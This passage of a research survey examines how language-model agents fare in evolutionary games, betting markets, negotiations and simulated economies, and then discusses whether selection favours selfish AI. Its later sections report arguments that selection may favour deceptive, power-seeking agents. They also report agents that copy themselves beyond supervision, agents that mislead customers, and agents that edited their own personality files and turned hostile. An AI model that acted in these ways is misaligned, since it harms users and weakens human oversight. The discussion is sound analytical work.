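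In groups of 64, the Selfish types took over most of the population in every game, and welfare was low. GPT's Selfish type led clearly in two of the games. In groups of four, Gemini's Selfish type led narrowly in the public goods game, and Gemini's two types together held 84% of the population in the common pool game. Only the collective risk game had the same leader at both group sizes.

Individual runs differed widely for some of these averages. Claude's 38% share in the large common pool groups had a standard error of about two points over 100 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 20 points between runs. Claude's Selfish type therefore probably did not lead in every run.

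Changing the strength of selection could also change which type led, which doesn't happen in a large population of two types without mutation. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong, GPT's Selfish type overtook Claude's in the large common pool groups, by 61% to 29%. When they made it a quarter as strong, Claude's Selfish type led GPT's in the small collective risk groups, by 33% to 22%.

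### Cooperation rates and final shares

Before the evolutionary runs, Willis and colleagues recorded every program's *behavioural fingerprint*, its responses to all 5,461 histories of a four-player, seven-round game. A developer might hope to predict from this which type will spread. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff in all three games, so the obvious guess is the type that cooperates least.

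The table below compares the fingerprints with the final shares, using figures from Willis and colleagues, who do not compare them in this way. The first number in each cell is a Selfish type's average cooperation rate in the fingerprints, and the second is its final share in groups of 64.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Selfish | 8%, 8% | 19%, 5% | 28%, 38% |
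| Gemini, Selfish | 14%, 16% | 22%, 6% | 12%, 14% |
| GPT, Selfish | 9%, 65% | 24%, 80% | 15%, 29% |

The least cooperative Selfish type did not win any of the three games. In the public goods game, Claude's and GPT's cooperation rates are too close to tell apart, so that game provides little evidence. In the other two games, the winner had the highest cooperation rate of the three types.

This does not mean that cooperating was an advantage. In the public goods and collective risk games, all members of a group receive the same shared benefit, so those who contribute less earn more than the rest of their group. Large groups all have a similar mix of types, so the winning type must have contributed less than its rivals in most of the games played. The fingerprint did not reflect this because it gives every possible history equal weight.

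Weighting all histories equally makes the average depend mainly on behaviour in the seventh and last round, when Selfish programs almost always defect, because three quarters of the histories (4,096 of 5,461) lead up to that round. In the evolution runs, the last round made up only a twentieth of each game. Equal weighting also means that half of the opponents cooperate on average, while very few did in the large groups.

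The programs closest to the average for each type in the public goods game show why this matters. Suppose 20 of a program's 63 opponents cooperated in each of the last two rounds. The typical Selfish program from Claude cooperates with a probability of 19/64, or about 30%. The typical one from GPT defects for the rest of the game, because fewer than half of its opponents cooperated twice in a row. GPT's program is more likely than Claude's to cooperate when most opponents do. This raises its average cooperation in the fingerprints, but most opponents rarely cooperate in a large group of Selfish programs.

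In the common pool game, the timing of cooperation also affects payoffs. Claude's Selfish programs take heavily at first and hold back more in later rounds, when the stock is likely to be low and they would gain little by taking more. They can therefore have a high cooperation rate without losing much payoff.

A better summary would weight each history by how often it occurs. But those frequencies depend on the mix of types in the population, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict. The forecaster can avoid this problem by testing each type among its own kind. When Willis and colleagues filled public goods groups with Selfish programs from a single model, GPT's groups had almost the lowest welfare possible, while Gemini's still did well. In this game, the test would have pointed to the eventual winner in large groups.

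### Why the size of the group matters

Cooperating means giving up more in a large group. In the public goods game, the pot is doubled and split equally, so a player who puts in one unit gets back half of it in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64.

Large groups also contain nearly the same mix of types as the whole population. If half of all users have Collective assistants, about one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of such assistants and does very well, so other users copy its members. A group of 64 has about a one in 18 quintillion chance of being entirely Collective. Willis and colleagues think this greater variation among small groups explains why Collective types did better in them in two of the games.

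*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) kept the group at six players and varied the size of the population. Five models from different companies played another collective risk game, choosing their contributions round by round. Each player starts with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability. A fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round.

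Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly 2 per round, whatever the risk. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If one such Qwen agent joins five Gemini agents, the pool ends at 118 and misses the target. At a 90% risk of losing everything, the Qwen agent keeps on average 2.2 of its 22 remaining units, slightly more than each Gemini agent, which keeps 2 of its 20.

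If these six agents are the whole population, the others will copy Qwen. But in a population of 30, most Gemini agents play in groups without Qwen and keep all 20 units. If groups form at random, Gemini agents average about 17 units, far more than Qwen's 2.2, so Qwen does not spread.

Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs for every pair of models, for every way of dividing the six places between them, at low, moderate and high risk. They used these payoffs to calculate which model would be most common in the long run. With six agents, Qwen was most common. With 30, Gemini was most common at moderate and high risk, but Qwen still was at low risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at a population of seven or eight.

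The winner could change when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the five models. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts evolved toward defection when individuals competed but stayed cooperative when groups competed.

### When the match may end at any moment

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against ten classic strategies, including Tit for Tat. They described each model by the four probabilities of cooperating that define a memory-one strategy. Each population had 24 agents, initially two of each type, and went through five phases of play, with copying between phases. They also varied the chance that a match would end after each round.

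The table shows two of the four probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, along with the number of agents each had in the last phase.

| Chance of ending after each round | 10% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini cooperates after both cooperated | 99% | 98% | 0% |
| GPT cooperates after both cooperated | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini cooperates after only the opponent defected | 3% | 2% | 0% |
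| GPT cooperates after only the opponent defected | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini agents in the last phase | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT agents in the last phase | 3 | 2 | 0 |

At a 75% chance of ending, matches lasted 1.3 rounds on average, and Always Defect never earns less than Tit for Tat in matches that short. So anyone who knew Gemini would almost always defect under these conditions could have predicted that it would do well. But its fingerprint at a 10% chance of ending would have suggested a cooperative agent. A fingerprint taken under one set of conditions can be badly wrong under another, especially for a model that adapts.

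Average scores would not have identified the winner either. Over the 75% tournament, Gemini earned 2.21 points per move and GPT 2.17. GPT earned its points in the early phases, when there were still cooperators to play with, whereas Gemini's average also included the last phases, when almost every agent was defecting.

At 25%, no type gained or lost any agents. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a stable balance, but their copying rule could produce the same result through rounding. The rule squares each type's score relative to the average and rounds the result to whole agents. A type with two agents gains a third only if it scores at least about 12% above average, and loses one only if it scores more than 13% below. Smaller differences have no effect, even if they persist.

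In a final tournament, three models played each other, a program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and a random player. Claude 3 Haiku forgave 63% of defections and went from four agents to five, GPT-4o mini forgave 47% and went from four to three, and Gemini forgave 9% and went from four to six. There was no simple relation between forgiveness and success. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran every condition only once, so differences of one or two agents are hard to interpret.

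### Newer models, languages and networks

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated an earlier experiment by Willis and others with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote Aggressive, Cooperative and Neutral programs for a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds. The three types then competed in a Moran process with 12 agents until one type had taken over. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this 500 times for each model under each of three prompts: a direct request, a request followed by self-criticism and revision, and a request that disguised the game as something else, such as a trade negotiation.

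When all types started with equal shares, the Aggressive type took over in 2% to 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected if payoffs made no difference. The Cooperative type won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, though sometimes only slightly more often than the Neutral type.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then tested four Chinese models. In the first study, each company's own model had turned the strategies into code, so differences in coding skill could have affected the results. This time GPT-5.4 Mini did all the coding. The Aggressive type won between 1% and 23% of runs. The Cooperative type won most often in six of the twelve combinations, and in nine when a different model recoded a tenth of the programs. The number of Aggressive wins barely changed after the recoding, so that result is the more reliable of the two.

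A model's country of origin did not help to predict the outcome. With the direct prompt, Aggressive programs won an average of 5% of runs for both the Chinese and the Western models. Among the Chinese models, they won 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8% for GLM-5.1, 2% for Kimi K2.5 and 1% for Qwen3-Max. Among the Western models, they won 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for each of the other three.

These results seem to contradict the finding that Selfish types win in groups of 64. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the copying rule or the size of the population explains the difference. The number of players in each game is another likely reason. In a long game between two players, a cooperator can punish a defector by defecting in return, but in a group of 64 the same response hurts everyone.

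The behaviour of the Aggressive programs fits this explanation. Qwen3-Max's Aggressive programs never cooperated and won least often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperated in 41% to 63% of rounds, depending on the opponent, and won most often. In two-player games, an aggressive program seems to need to cooperate some of the time to avoid constant punishment.

When noise flipped one move in ten at random, Aggressive programs won between 14% and 44% of runs from equal starting shares, depending on the model. Qwen3-Max had looked safest without noise, when its Aggressive programs won 1% of runs, but with noise they won 44%, the largest increase for any model. Programs that retaliate can end up punishing each other for accidental defections, whereas a program that always defects has no cooperation to lose.

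Language and network shape also affect cooperation. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* followed 50 GPT-4o agents for 100 generations, with strategies written in English, French or Hindi. Cooperation lasted in every language and on every network, which agrees with the other two-player results. But the Hindi populations drifted towards defection, and the French ones fluctuated most. Cooperation was highest on networks where a few agents have many links and most have few. It fluctuated widely on star networks and on networks where every agent is linked to every other.

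Fingerprints also go out of date as companies release new models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports how often many models cooperated after their partner had cooperated. The rate was 93% for Claude Opus 4.6, 65% for a GPT-5.4 model and 2% for GPT-5 Nano. Knowing which company made a model is not enough to predict its behaviour, so a developer would have to test each release separately.

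### Forecasts from payoff tables

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, came closest to forecasting a population from local facts alone. They gave each agent, running the model Kimi K2, one of three aims: to maximise its own payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting others, or to use deception where it helped. The agents met in pairs and wrote programs to play for them. Before writing each new version, an agent could read its opponent's previous program.

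Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs for each pairing of three agent types into a table and applied the replicator equation to it. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The agents that simply maximised their payoff took over this game from any mix of the three types. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting shares.

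These predictions are for an idealized, infinitely large population and are based on ten runs per pairing. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not test them by letting an actual population of agents evolve.

They also tested whether models can predict a program's behaviour by reading it, which would take less effort than playing many trial games. The models had to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate in every round of a ten-round game against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, even when the programs' names gave no clues.

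Forecasts published before a run are rare in this field. Before testing the Chinese models, Zúñiga Bolívar registered the hypotheses that cooperation would usually win and that the companies' models would differ. Neither was a forecast of how often a particular type would take over. Willis and colleagues describe their analysis as "structural rather than predictive".

The two studies by Zúñiga Bolívar allow a test after the fact. Both report an index, which is the Aggressive type's average payoff against all three types divided by the Cooperative type's. It ranges from 0.45 to 0.93 for the Western models, and the Aggressive type tends to win more often when the index is higher. A straight line fitted to the twelve Western combinations predicts the Aggressive type's win rate for the Chinese models with an average error of about 3 percentage points. Forecasting the Western average for every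 Chinese combination gives an error of about 5 points.

A single index computed from pairwise games can predict the outcome in a simulated population of models that were not used to fit the line. But the simulation uses payoffs from those same games to determine which models are copied, so the index already contains most of what determines the outcome. None of these experiments tested such a forecast on real users.

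## Experiments with language models in markets

In the evolution experiments, researchers chose the rule for copying successful agents. A market doesn't need such a rule, because each bet, sale or contract changes how much money the agents have. Researchers have put language models into betting pools, marketplaces, negotiations and a simulated town. For each experiment, we can ask whether the winners could have been predicted early from how much an agent knew, how fast it answered, how capable its model was or how much money it started with.

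### Claimed information in a betting pool

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested the relative-entropy law on agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and published the predictions before running the experiment. Three agents each learn something about three coin tosses, which have eight equally likely outcomes. Each then states a probability for every outcome.

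An agent's *claimed information* is the relative entropy between its stated probabilities and the original ones, averaged over everything it might see. An agent that sees one toss should give each of the four outcomes that fit it a probability of 1/4, up from 1/8, so it claims ln 2, or 0.693 nats. An agent that sees two tosses should claim 1.386 nats, and one that sees a single toss through a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time should claim 0.368 nats.

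The agents then bet in a shared pool, with stakes in proportion to their stated probabilities. The odds cancel when one compares two agents, which leaves the prediction

difference in growth = difference in claimed information.

This is an identity if agents reason perfectly by Bayes' rule, but it can fail for real agents because their probabilities may be badly calibrated. Suppose two agents have sensors that are right 90% of the time. The first treats its sensor as 90% reliable, and the second treats its sensor as 95% reliable. The second agent claims 0.127 nats more than the first but would grow 0.021 nats per round slower.

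The largest deviation from the law was 0.0457 nats, just within Qian's limit of 0.05. But the test was less demanding than this suggests, because in each of the four arrangements all three agents had the same amount of information, so perfect agents would have grown at the same rate. In three arrangements, the agents' claimed information matched the correct value to about four decimal places. In the fourth, one agent claimed 1.301 nats instead of 1.386. The law therefore predicted a gap in growth of 0.085 nats, and the measured gap differed from that prediction by more than half. The experiment is better evidence that Claude was well calibrated on simple problems than that the law predicts large differences in growth.

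Redundant evidence can make an agent's probabilities worse. In the fourth arrangement, each agent saw a different pair of the three tosses. When Qian showed one agent two of these pairs, which together reveal all three tosses, its probabilities were worth the full 2.08 nats. When Qian added the third pair, which contained nothing new, their value fell to 1.77 nats. A forecaster should therefore measure an agent's stated probabilities instead of counting its sources.

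### When agents choose their own bets

Qian calculated those growth rates by assuming that agents stake exactly according to their beliefs. In a separate live market, the three agents chose their own stakes for 40 rounds and carried their winnings forward. In each round, they all saw the same toss, but through different sensors, with error rates of 0%, 10% and 25%. The agent with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs.

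Betting theory predicts an outcome this extreme. If all three agents had followed the Kelly rule, the best-informed one would have gained 0.325 nats per round on the second-best, which would have multiplied its relative wealth by about 440,000 over 40 rounds.

Qian also predicted that two agents who always saw the same toss would end up equally rich. This happened in only two of the five runs. In two others, the agents' combined wealth was split 75% to 25% and 37.5% to 62.5%. Qian attributes this to all-in bets, which meant that one round in which the agents happened to bet differently could do permanent damage. Neither agent was wiped out in these two runs, but the loser could not catch up, because agents that bet alike multiply their wealth by the same factor.

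Qian could not score the fifth run, because in one round nobody had bet on the outcome that occurred. This cannot happen if agents bet according to their beliefs, since an agent that sees one toss correctly should put money on all four outcomes that fit it. So although the agents' stated probabilities were accurate, at least some of their bets did not follow them. A large difference in information was still enough to identify the winner. When information was equal, luck decided who was richer, and its effects lasted.

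### Twenty agents choosing where to gather

In Qian's second experiment, 20 agents repeatedly chose one of 16 places arranged in a line. The payout rose in equal steps from place 0 to a peak at place 12 and then fell. Place 0 also paid a bonus, and agents earned a little extra for choosing the same place as their neighbours. A formula from population theory predicted that the agents' average position would change smoothly as the reward and the bonus changed.

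The formula assumes that agents stay spread out, but they clustered in all 72 runs. When the bonus was larger than the peak reward, all 20 agents went to place 0 in every run. When the peak reward was much larger than the bonus, they gathered at or near place 12. The table shows their average final place in the three settings where the reward was only slightly larger. Each row uses a different random seed, which fixes the simulation's own random choices.

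| Seed | Bonus 2, peak reward 3.0 | Bonus 6, peak reward 8.4 | Bonus 18, peak reward 24.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Under the sixth seed, the agents gathered at the place with the lower payout in all three settings. Qian attributes such outcomes to chance early in a run. But most seeds led to nearly the same place in every setting, which suggests that the starting conditions fixed by the seed mattered more than randomness in Claude's answers. If so, someone who had watched one run could have predicted the outcomes of other runs with the same seed.

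Qian also changed the payouts in the second setting. Raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 did not bring the agents to place 0, but lowering the peak reward from 8.4 to 2.4 brought every agent there in all eight runs. The second change was much larger and made the bonus the better payout, so a simple comparison of payouts would have predicted both results.

All of these results come from one researcher, who tested one company's model in groups of 3 to 20 agents. The code, the data and every model response are public, and the experiment cost $139, so others could easily repeat it with different models.

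### The advantage of answering first

In many markets, an agent earns nothing until it wins a customer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which assistants shop on behalf of customers and other agents sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one.

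Assistants chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The smallest advantage they describe was for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, which accepted 60% of first offers and 13% of third offers. A business's place in the search results mattered much less for the strongest models, which chose among three identical businesses almost evenly.

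If the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first one, so the success rates do not show how much worse an early offer could be and still win. But another result suggests that taking the first offer can hurt customers. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 44% with GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor offers that arrived early.

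Later studies also found that the order of options matters. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers are strongly biased towards options that come first. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, counts a model's preferences as measurable only if the model passes a check for order effects.

To predict sales in such a market, one would therefore compare the businesses' response times, since the advantage comes from answering before rivals do. The forecast also depends on how customers' assistants choose. If they waited for several offers and compared them, most of this advantage could disappear.

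### When faster trading helps

Making an agent faster can also make it less accurate. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated rapid trading in Nvidia and Amazon shares, using price records from one day in August 2024. Faster agents got better prices. The agents ran Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion or 14 billion parameters, which the researchers sped up by storing numbers less precisely, making errors more likely.

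| Model size | Response time (milliseconds) | Return over the day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 1,302 | 17.2% |
| 14 billion | 801 | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 713 | 26.5% |
| 14 billion | 623 | 12.9% |
| 7 billion | 619 | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 394 | −12.9% |

The larger model earned more as it got faster, until the loss of precision damaged its decisions. The smaller model lost money at every speed, and its fastest versions lost more than its slowest. The simulation's rules guaranteed that speed would have some value, so the useful finding is how soon errors outweighed it. A forecaster who looked only at response time would have picked the wrong winner here, though usually the right one in the Microsoft market. The forecaster would first need to know whether the agents' decisions make money.

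### Stronger models in negotiations

The best evidence that a more capable model earns more comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of its employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings for them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market with the same people and goods. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

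Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, it got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price.

People hardly noticed the difference and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. If users choose models by satisfaction, a model that earns more money may gain few new users by doing so.

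Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the size and price of an order, and only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. Among models from the same company, the stronger model did better. GPT-5.2 kept 65% of the joint profit when it sold to GPT-5 mini, which kept only 48% when the roles were reversed.

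Stronger models were also less likely to accept contracts that would lose them money. In 19% of the negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted such a contract, although its instructions forbade this. The strongest models never did so when they bargained with copies of themselves.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what their negotiating partners valued. The agents understood this and used it in their reasoning, but they did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the outcome. In a betting pool, accurate beliefs earn money automatically, but a negotiator also has to work out how to use what it knows.

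Training can teach a model to test how buyers respond to a price instead of relying on their opening bids. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example in which an untrained seller focused on the buyer with the highest opening bid, $10.50, never approached the buyer with the largest budget, and captured 1.5% of the possible gain. A trained seller first quoted its full price of $34.99 to all three buyers to see how each would respond, and captured 84.7%.

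### A payoff table for three rival models

Liang and Xu found no simple ranking by strength between companies. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit when the three companies' strongest models bargained with each other or with copies of themselves.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro sells | 43% | 54% | 61% |
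| Qwen3-Max sells | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against every seller and the worst seller against every buyer. Liang and Xu emphasise that Gemini had the highest average as a buyer against other companies' models, but these averages include Gemini's purchases from Qwen, the weakest seller, and exclude Qwen's purchases from itself.

Liang and Xu do not build a payoff table like those in the theory, but their figures are enough to make one. Suppose every agent buys half the time and sells half the time. Gemini then averages 56% of the profit against GPT, 50% against other Gemini agents and 59% against Qwen. It gets more against each opponent than GPT or Qwen would. If users copied agents according to their share of the profit, replicator dynamics would therefore lead to a population of Gemini agents from any starting mix. If firms used the models only for buying, Qwen would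 dominate instead.

Nobody has tested this forecast, and instructions could make it wrong. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each round of delay would reduce each side's profit. When the buyer lost 10% per round and the seller 60%, buyers got about 71% of the joint profit. When the rates were reversed, buyers got about 40%. The four factors that Liang and Xu analysed, which included a model's strength but not the company that made it, together explained only about 15% of the total variation, and the rates of loss accounted for 90% of that share. The outcome of a single negotiation therefore remained hard to predict.

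### Traders that respond to other traders

A test of each model among its own kind can miss how it will behave in mixed company. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) recreated a laboratory market in which six traders forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset is worth 60, based on its dividends and the interest rate, but the price depends on what the traders expect:

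price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) ÷ 1.05.

If all six expect 60, the price is 60. If five expect 200 and one expects 60, the price is about 171, and a trader who had forecast 60 for that period earns nothing.

When all six traders used Gemini 3 Flash, they always forecast 60, and groups of GPT-5 Mini traders stayed very close to it. Saxena and colleagues then put each model into a market with five traders running Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that produces price bubbles. Both models started at 60 and then began to follow the trend. Gemini earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen traders in its market. GPT-5 Mini earned 320, less than the 406 earned by the Qwen traders it competed with.

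When each model was tested only with copies of itself, both valued the asset almost perfectly, so those tests would not have revealed this difference. Gemini's explanations suggest that it did better because it soon began to predict what the other traders would forecast. GPT-5 Mini shifted more gradually from relying on the asset's underlying value to following the recent trend.

The market as a whole could be even harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues combined six models, each of which either always or never produced bubbles when it traded only with copies of itself. In 50 runs of the same mixture, bubbles formed about half the time. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that auction prices approached the level predicted by economic theory less closely with language models than with people. Forecasts that assume prices will settle quickly may therefore fail in such markets.

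### Starting wealth in a simulated town

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) found in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* that starting wealth was the best predictor of later wealth. They put 100 agents in a simulation of a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, where the agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. In the main runs, every agent used the same Qwen model. The simulation tracked every rupee for up to 26 simulated weeks.

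Regmi and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 if one agent has nearly everything. They also measured how closely the agents' final wealth ranking matched their initial one, on a scale where 1 means that no agent changed rank.

| Length | Runs | Match with starting ranks | Gini coefficient | Held by the richest tenth |
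|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 0.672 | 58% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 0.654 | 54% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 0.643 | 51% |

The richest agents at the start were usually still among the richest at the end, but starting rank became a less reliable predictor over time. After two weeks, 21% of agents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking, and after 12 weeks, 45% had. Wealth also became slightly less concentrated, so a close match between starting and later ranks does not mean that the rich are pulling ahead.

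To test whether money brings in more money, Regmi and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of the typical agent's wealth. Thirteen simulated days later, the resulting advantage had not grown. The agents still had 97% of it because they had spent very little of the money. The advantage might have compounded in a market where they could have invested the money.

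When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but total wages rose only 3%, an increase that could have been due to chance. Owners rarely changed their prices, and most of the extra money stayed with the businesses. An agent's gain from a boom would therefore depend more on whether it owned a business than on how much it worked.

Because all the agents in a run used the same model, the study can't show which model would become richest. But the choice of model affected how well starting wealth predicted later wealth. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the number of agents that moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution within two weeks rose by 62%, and the typical agent ended up 23% poorer. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on either measure.

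## Deployed agents: what selects them and who gains attention and resources

In the experiments described so far, researchers set the rules for how agents could spread or earn money. Outside the laboratory, developers decide which models to release, users decide which to keep, and agents sometimes copy from one another. A forecaster has to know which of these is happening before choosing what to measure.

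### Whether natural selection acts on AI

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection:

- Its members vary.
- Some variants survive and reproduce more than others.
- Offspring tend to inherit whatever caused the difference.

The conditions do not require genes, and commercial AI seems to meet them. Companies offer many different models, customers prefer some to others, and developers build new models from what worked in the old ones.

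In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this process will favour selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* to dispute it. Hendrycks expects competing companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI to beat those that hold back. They will adopt the most effective agents they can get, and he expects that these agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". In nature, altruism evolves among relatives or where others return the help. Hendrycks doubts that either condition would hold between people and far more capable machines. AI generations can also follow each other much faster than biological ones, which would leave people little time to react.

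### Breeding instead of blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds are docile because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself, and people can choose obedience as easily as breeders can.

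The comparison with nature is also inexact in other ways. Companies borrow ideas from rivals, so a useful feature does not stay in one line of descent, and engineers can redesign a system completely instead of waiting for small changes to add up.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not force companies to release dangerous systems against their wishes. They point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They admit that AI has many more uses than a reactor, and therefore many more ways to go wrong. They also argue that an AI hiding selfish aims from the people selecting it would have to be selfish already, so selection would not explain where the selfishness came from.

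They do not claim that domesticated AI is safe. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army might want lethal machines. They also agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", meaning they copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision.

### What users reward and what they can see

Part of the disagreement is about the word "selfish". Boudry and Friederich use it for an AI that wants to keep existing whatever its designers want. The simulation of 512 users shows another danger. Users controlled all the copying, so the assistants were fully domesticated. Yet in groups of 64, assistants told to put their own users first took over most of the population, and everyone earned little. These assistants did not aim to survive. Users selected them because each user gained at the others' expense.

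Breeding also works only on traits that the breeder notices. A dog that bites is easy to identify, but in Anthropic's market experiment people hardly noticed whether a stronger or a weaker model had bargained for them. Suppose some sales agents mislead customers slightly more often than others and sell more as a result. A firm that keeps the agents with the most sales will spread the habit without meaning to, even if none of the agents has a hidden aim.

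Boudry and Friederich would expect developers to test for such habits and remove them. Whether that works depends on how profitable the habit is and how often the tests catch it, and we can't estimate either from an analogy with dogs or reactors. Their reply is a good reason to doubt that selection will produce a drive for self-preservation by default, but a weaker reason to expect that the agents people choose will be good for people as a group.

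### Agents that consist largely of a text file

OpenClaw is a program that lets a language model act on its own over long periods. Each agent's owner describes its personality in a text file, which anyone with access can copy. A new type of agent can therefore spread without anyone training a new model.

In 2026, some people who work on AI safety discussed whether such personalities could start to spread themselves. For example, an agent might persuade users or other agents to copy its file. The files best at getting copied would then become common, whether or not they were useful. This would meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, and humans would lose at least some control over reproduction.

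How far a type would keep its character this way depends on how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the file. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, tested this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. They ran 13 agents for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One was a control with default settings, and the other 12 differed from it in their personality file, model or operating rules.

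The agents' average contributions ranged from 9 to 261 words when they had the same model and different personalities, and from 92 to 216 words when they had the default personality and five different models. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file had the largest effect. But the 9-word agent had instructions to speak rarely, and excluding that agent narrows the range for personalities to 84 to 261 words, not much wider than the range for models. Each setting also had only one agent, so the experiment does not show how much two identical agents would have differed.

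A forecaster should therefore treat the model and its file together as the type, and test both. Wilson and colleagues did not let their agents edit their own files, because other agents with that permission had changed personality and some had become hostile. Where owners allow such edits, a type may change too quickly for test results to stay valid.

### How unequal attention is on Moltbook

Moltbook works like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic communities, comment on each other's posts and vote. Several teams have measured how unequally activity and attention are spread, often with the Gini coefficient, which rises towards 1 as inequality grows.

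*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covered Moltbook's first three and a half days. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covered twelve days, and *MoltGraph* (2026) covered 30. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) used data from the morning of 2 February.

| | Active agents | What they measured | Result |
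|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 6,159 | posts and comments written | Gini 0.839 |
| Price and colleagues | 15,083 | posts written | Gini 0.601 |
| Price and colleagues | 15,083 | comments written | Gini 0.926 |
| Price and colleagues | 15,083 | upvotes received | Gini 0.992 |
| Hou and Ji | 17,417 | incoming interactions | top 10% had nearly half |
| *MoltGraph* | 11,874 | overall engagement | top 1% had 29% |

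Activity is more unequal among agents on Moltbook than among people on Reddit. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared communities on the two sites and found a Gini coefficient for activity of 0.84 on Moltbook and 0.47 on Reddit. The most active 1% of authors wrote 48% of the content on Moltbook and 13.5% on Reddit.

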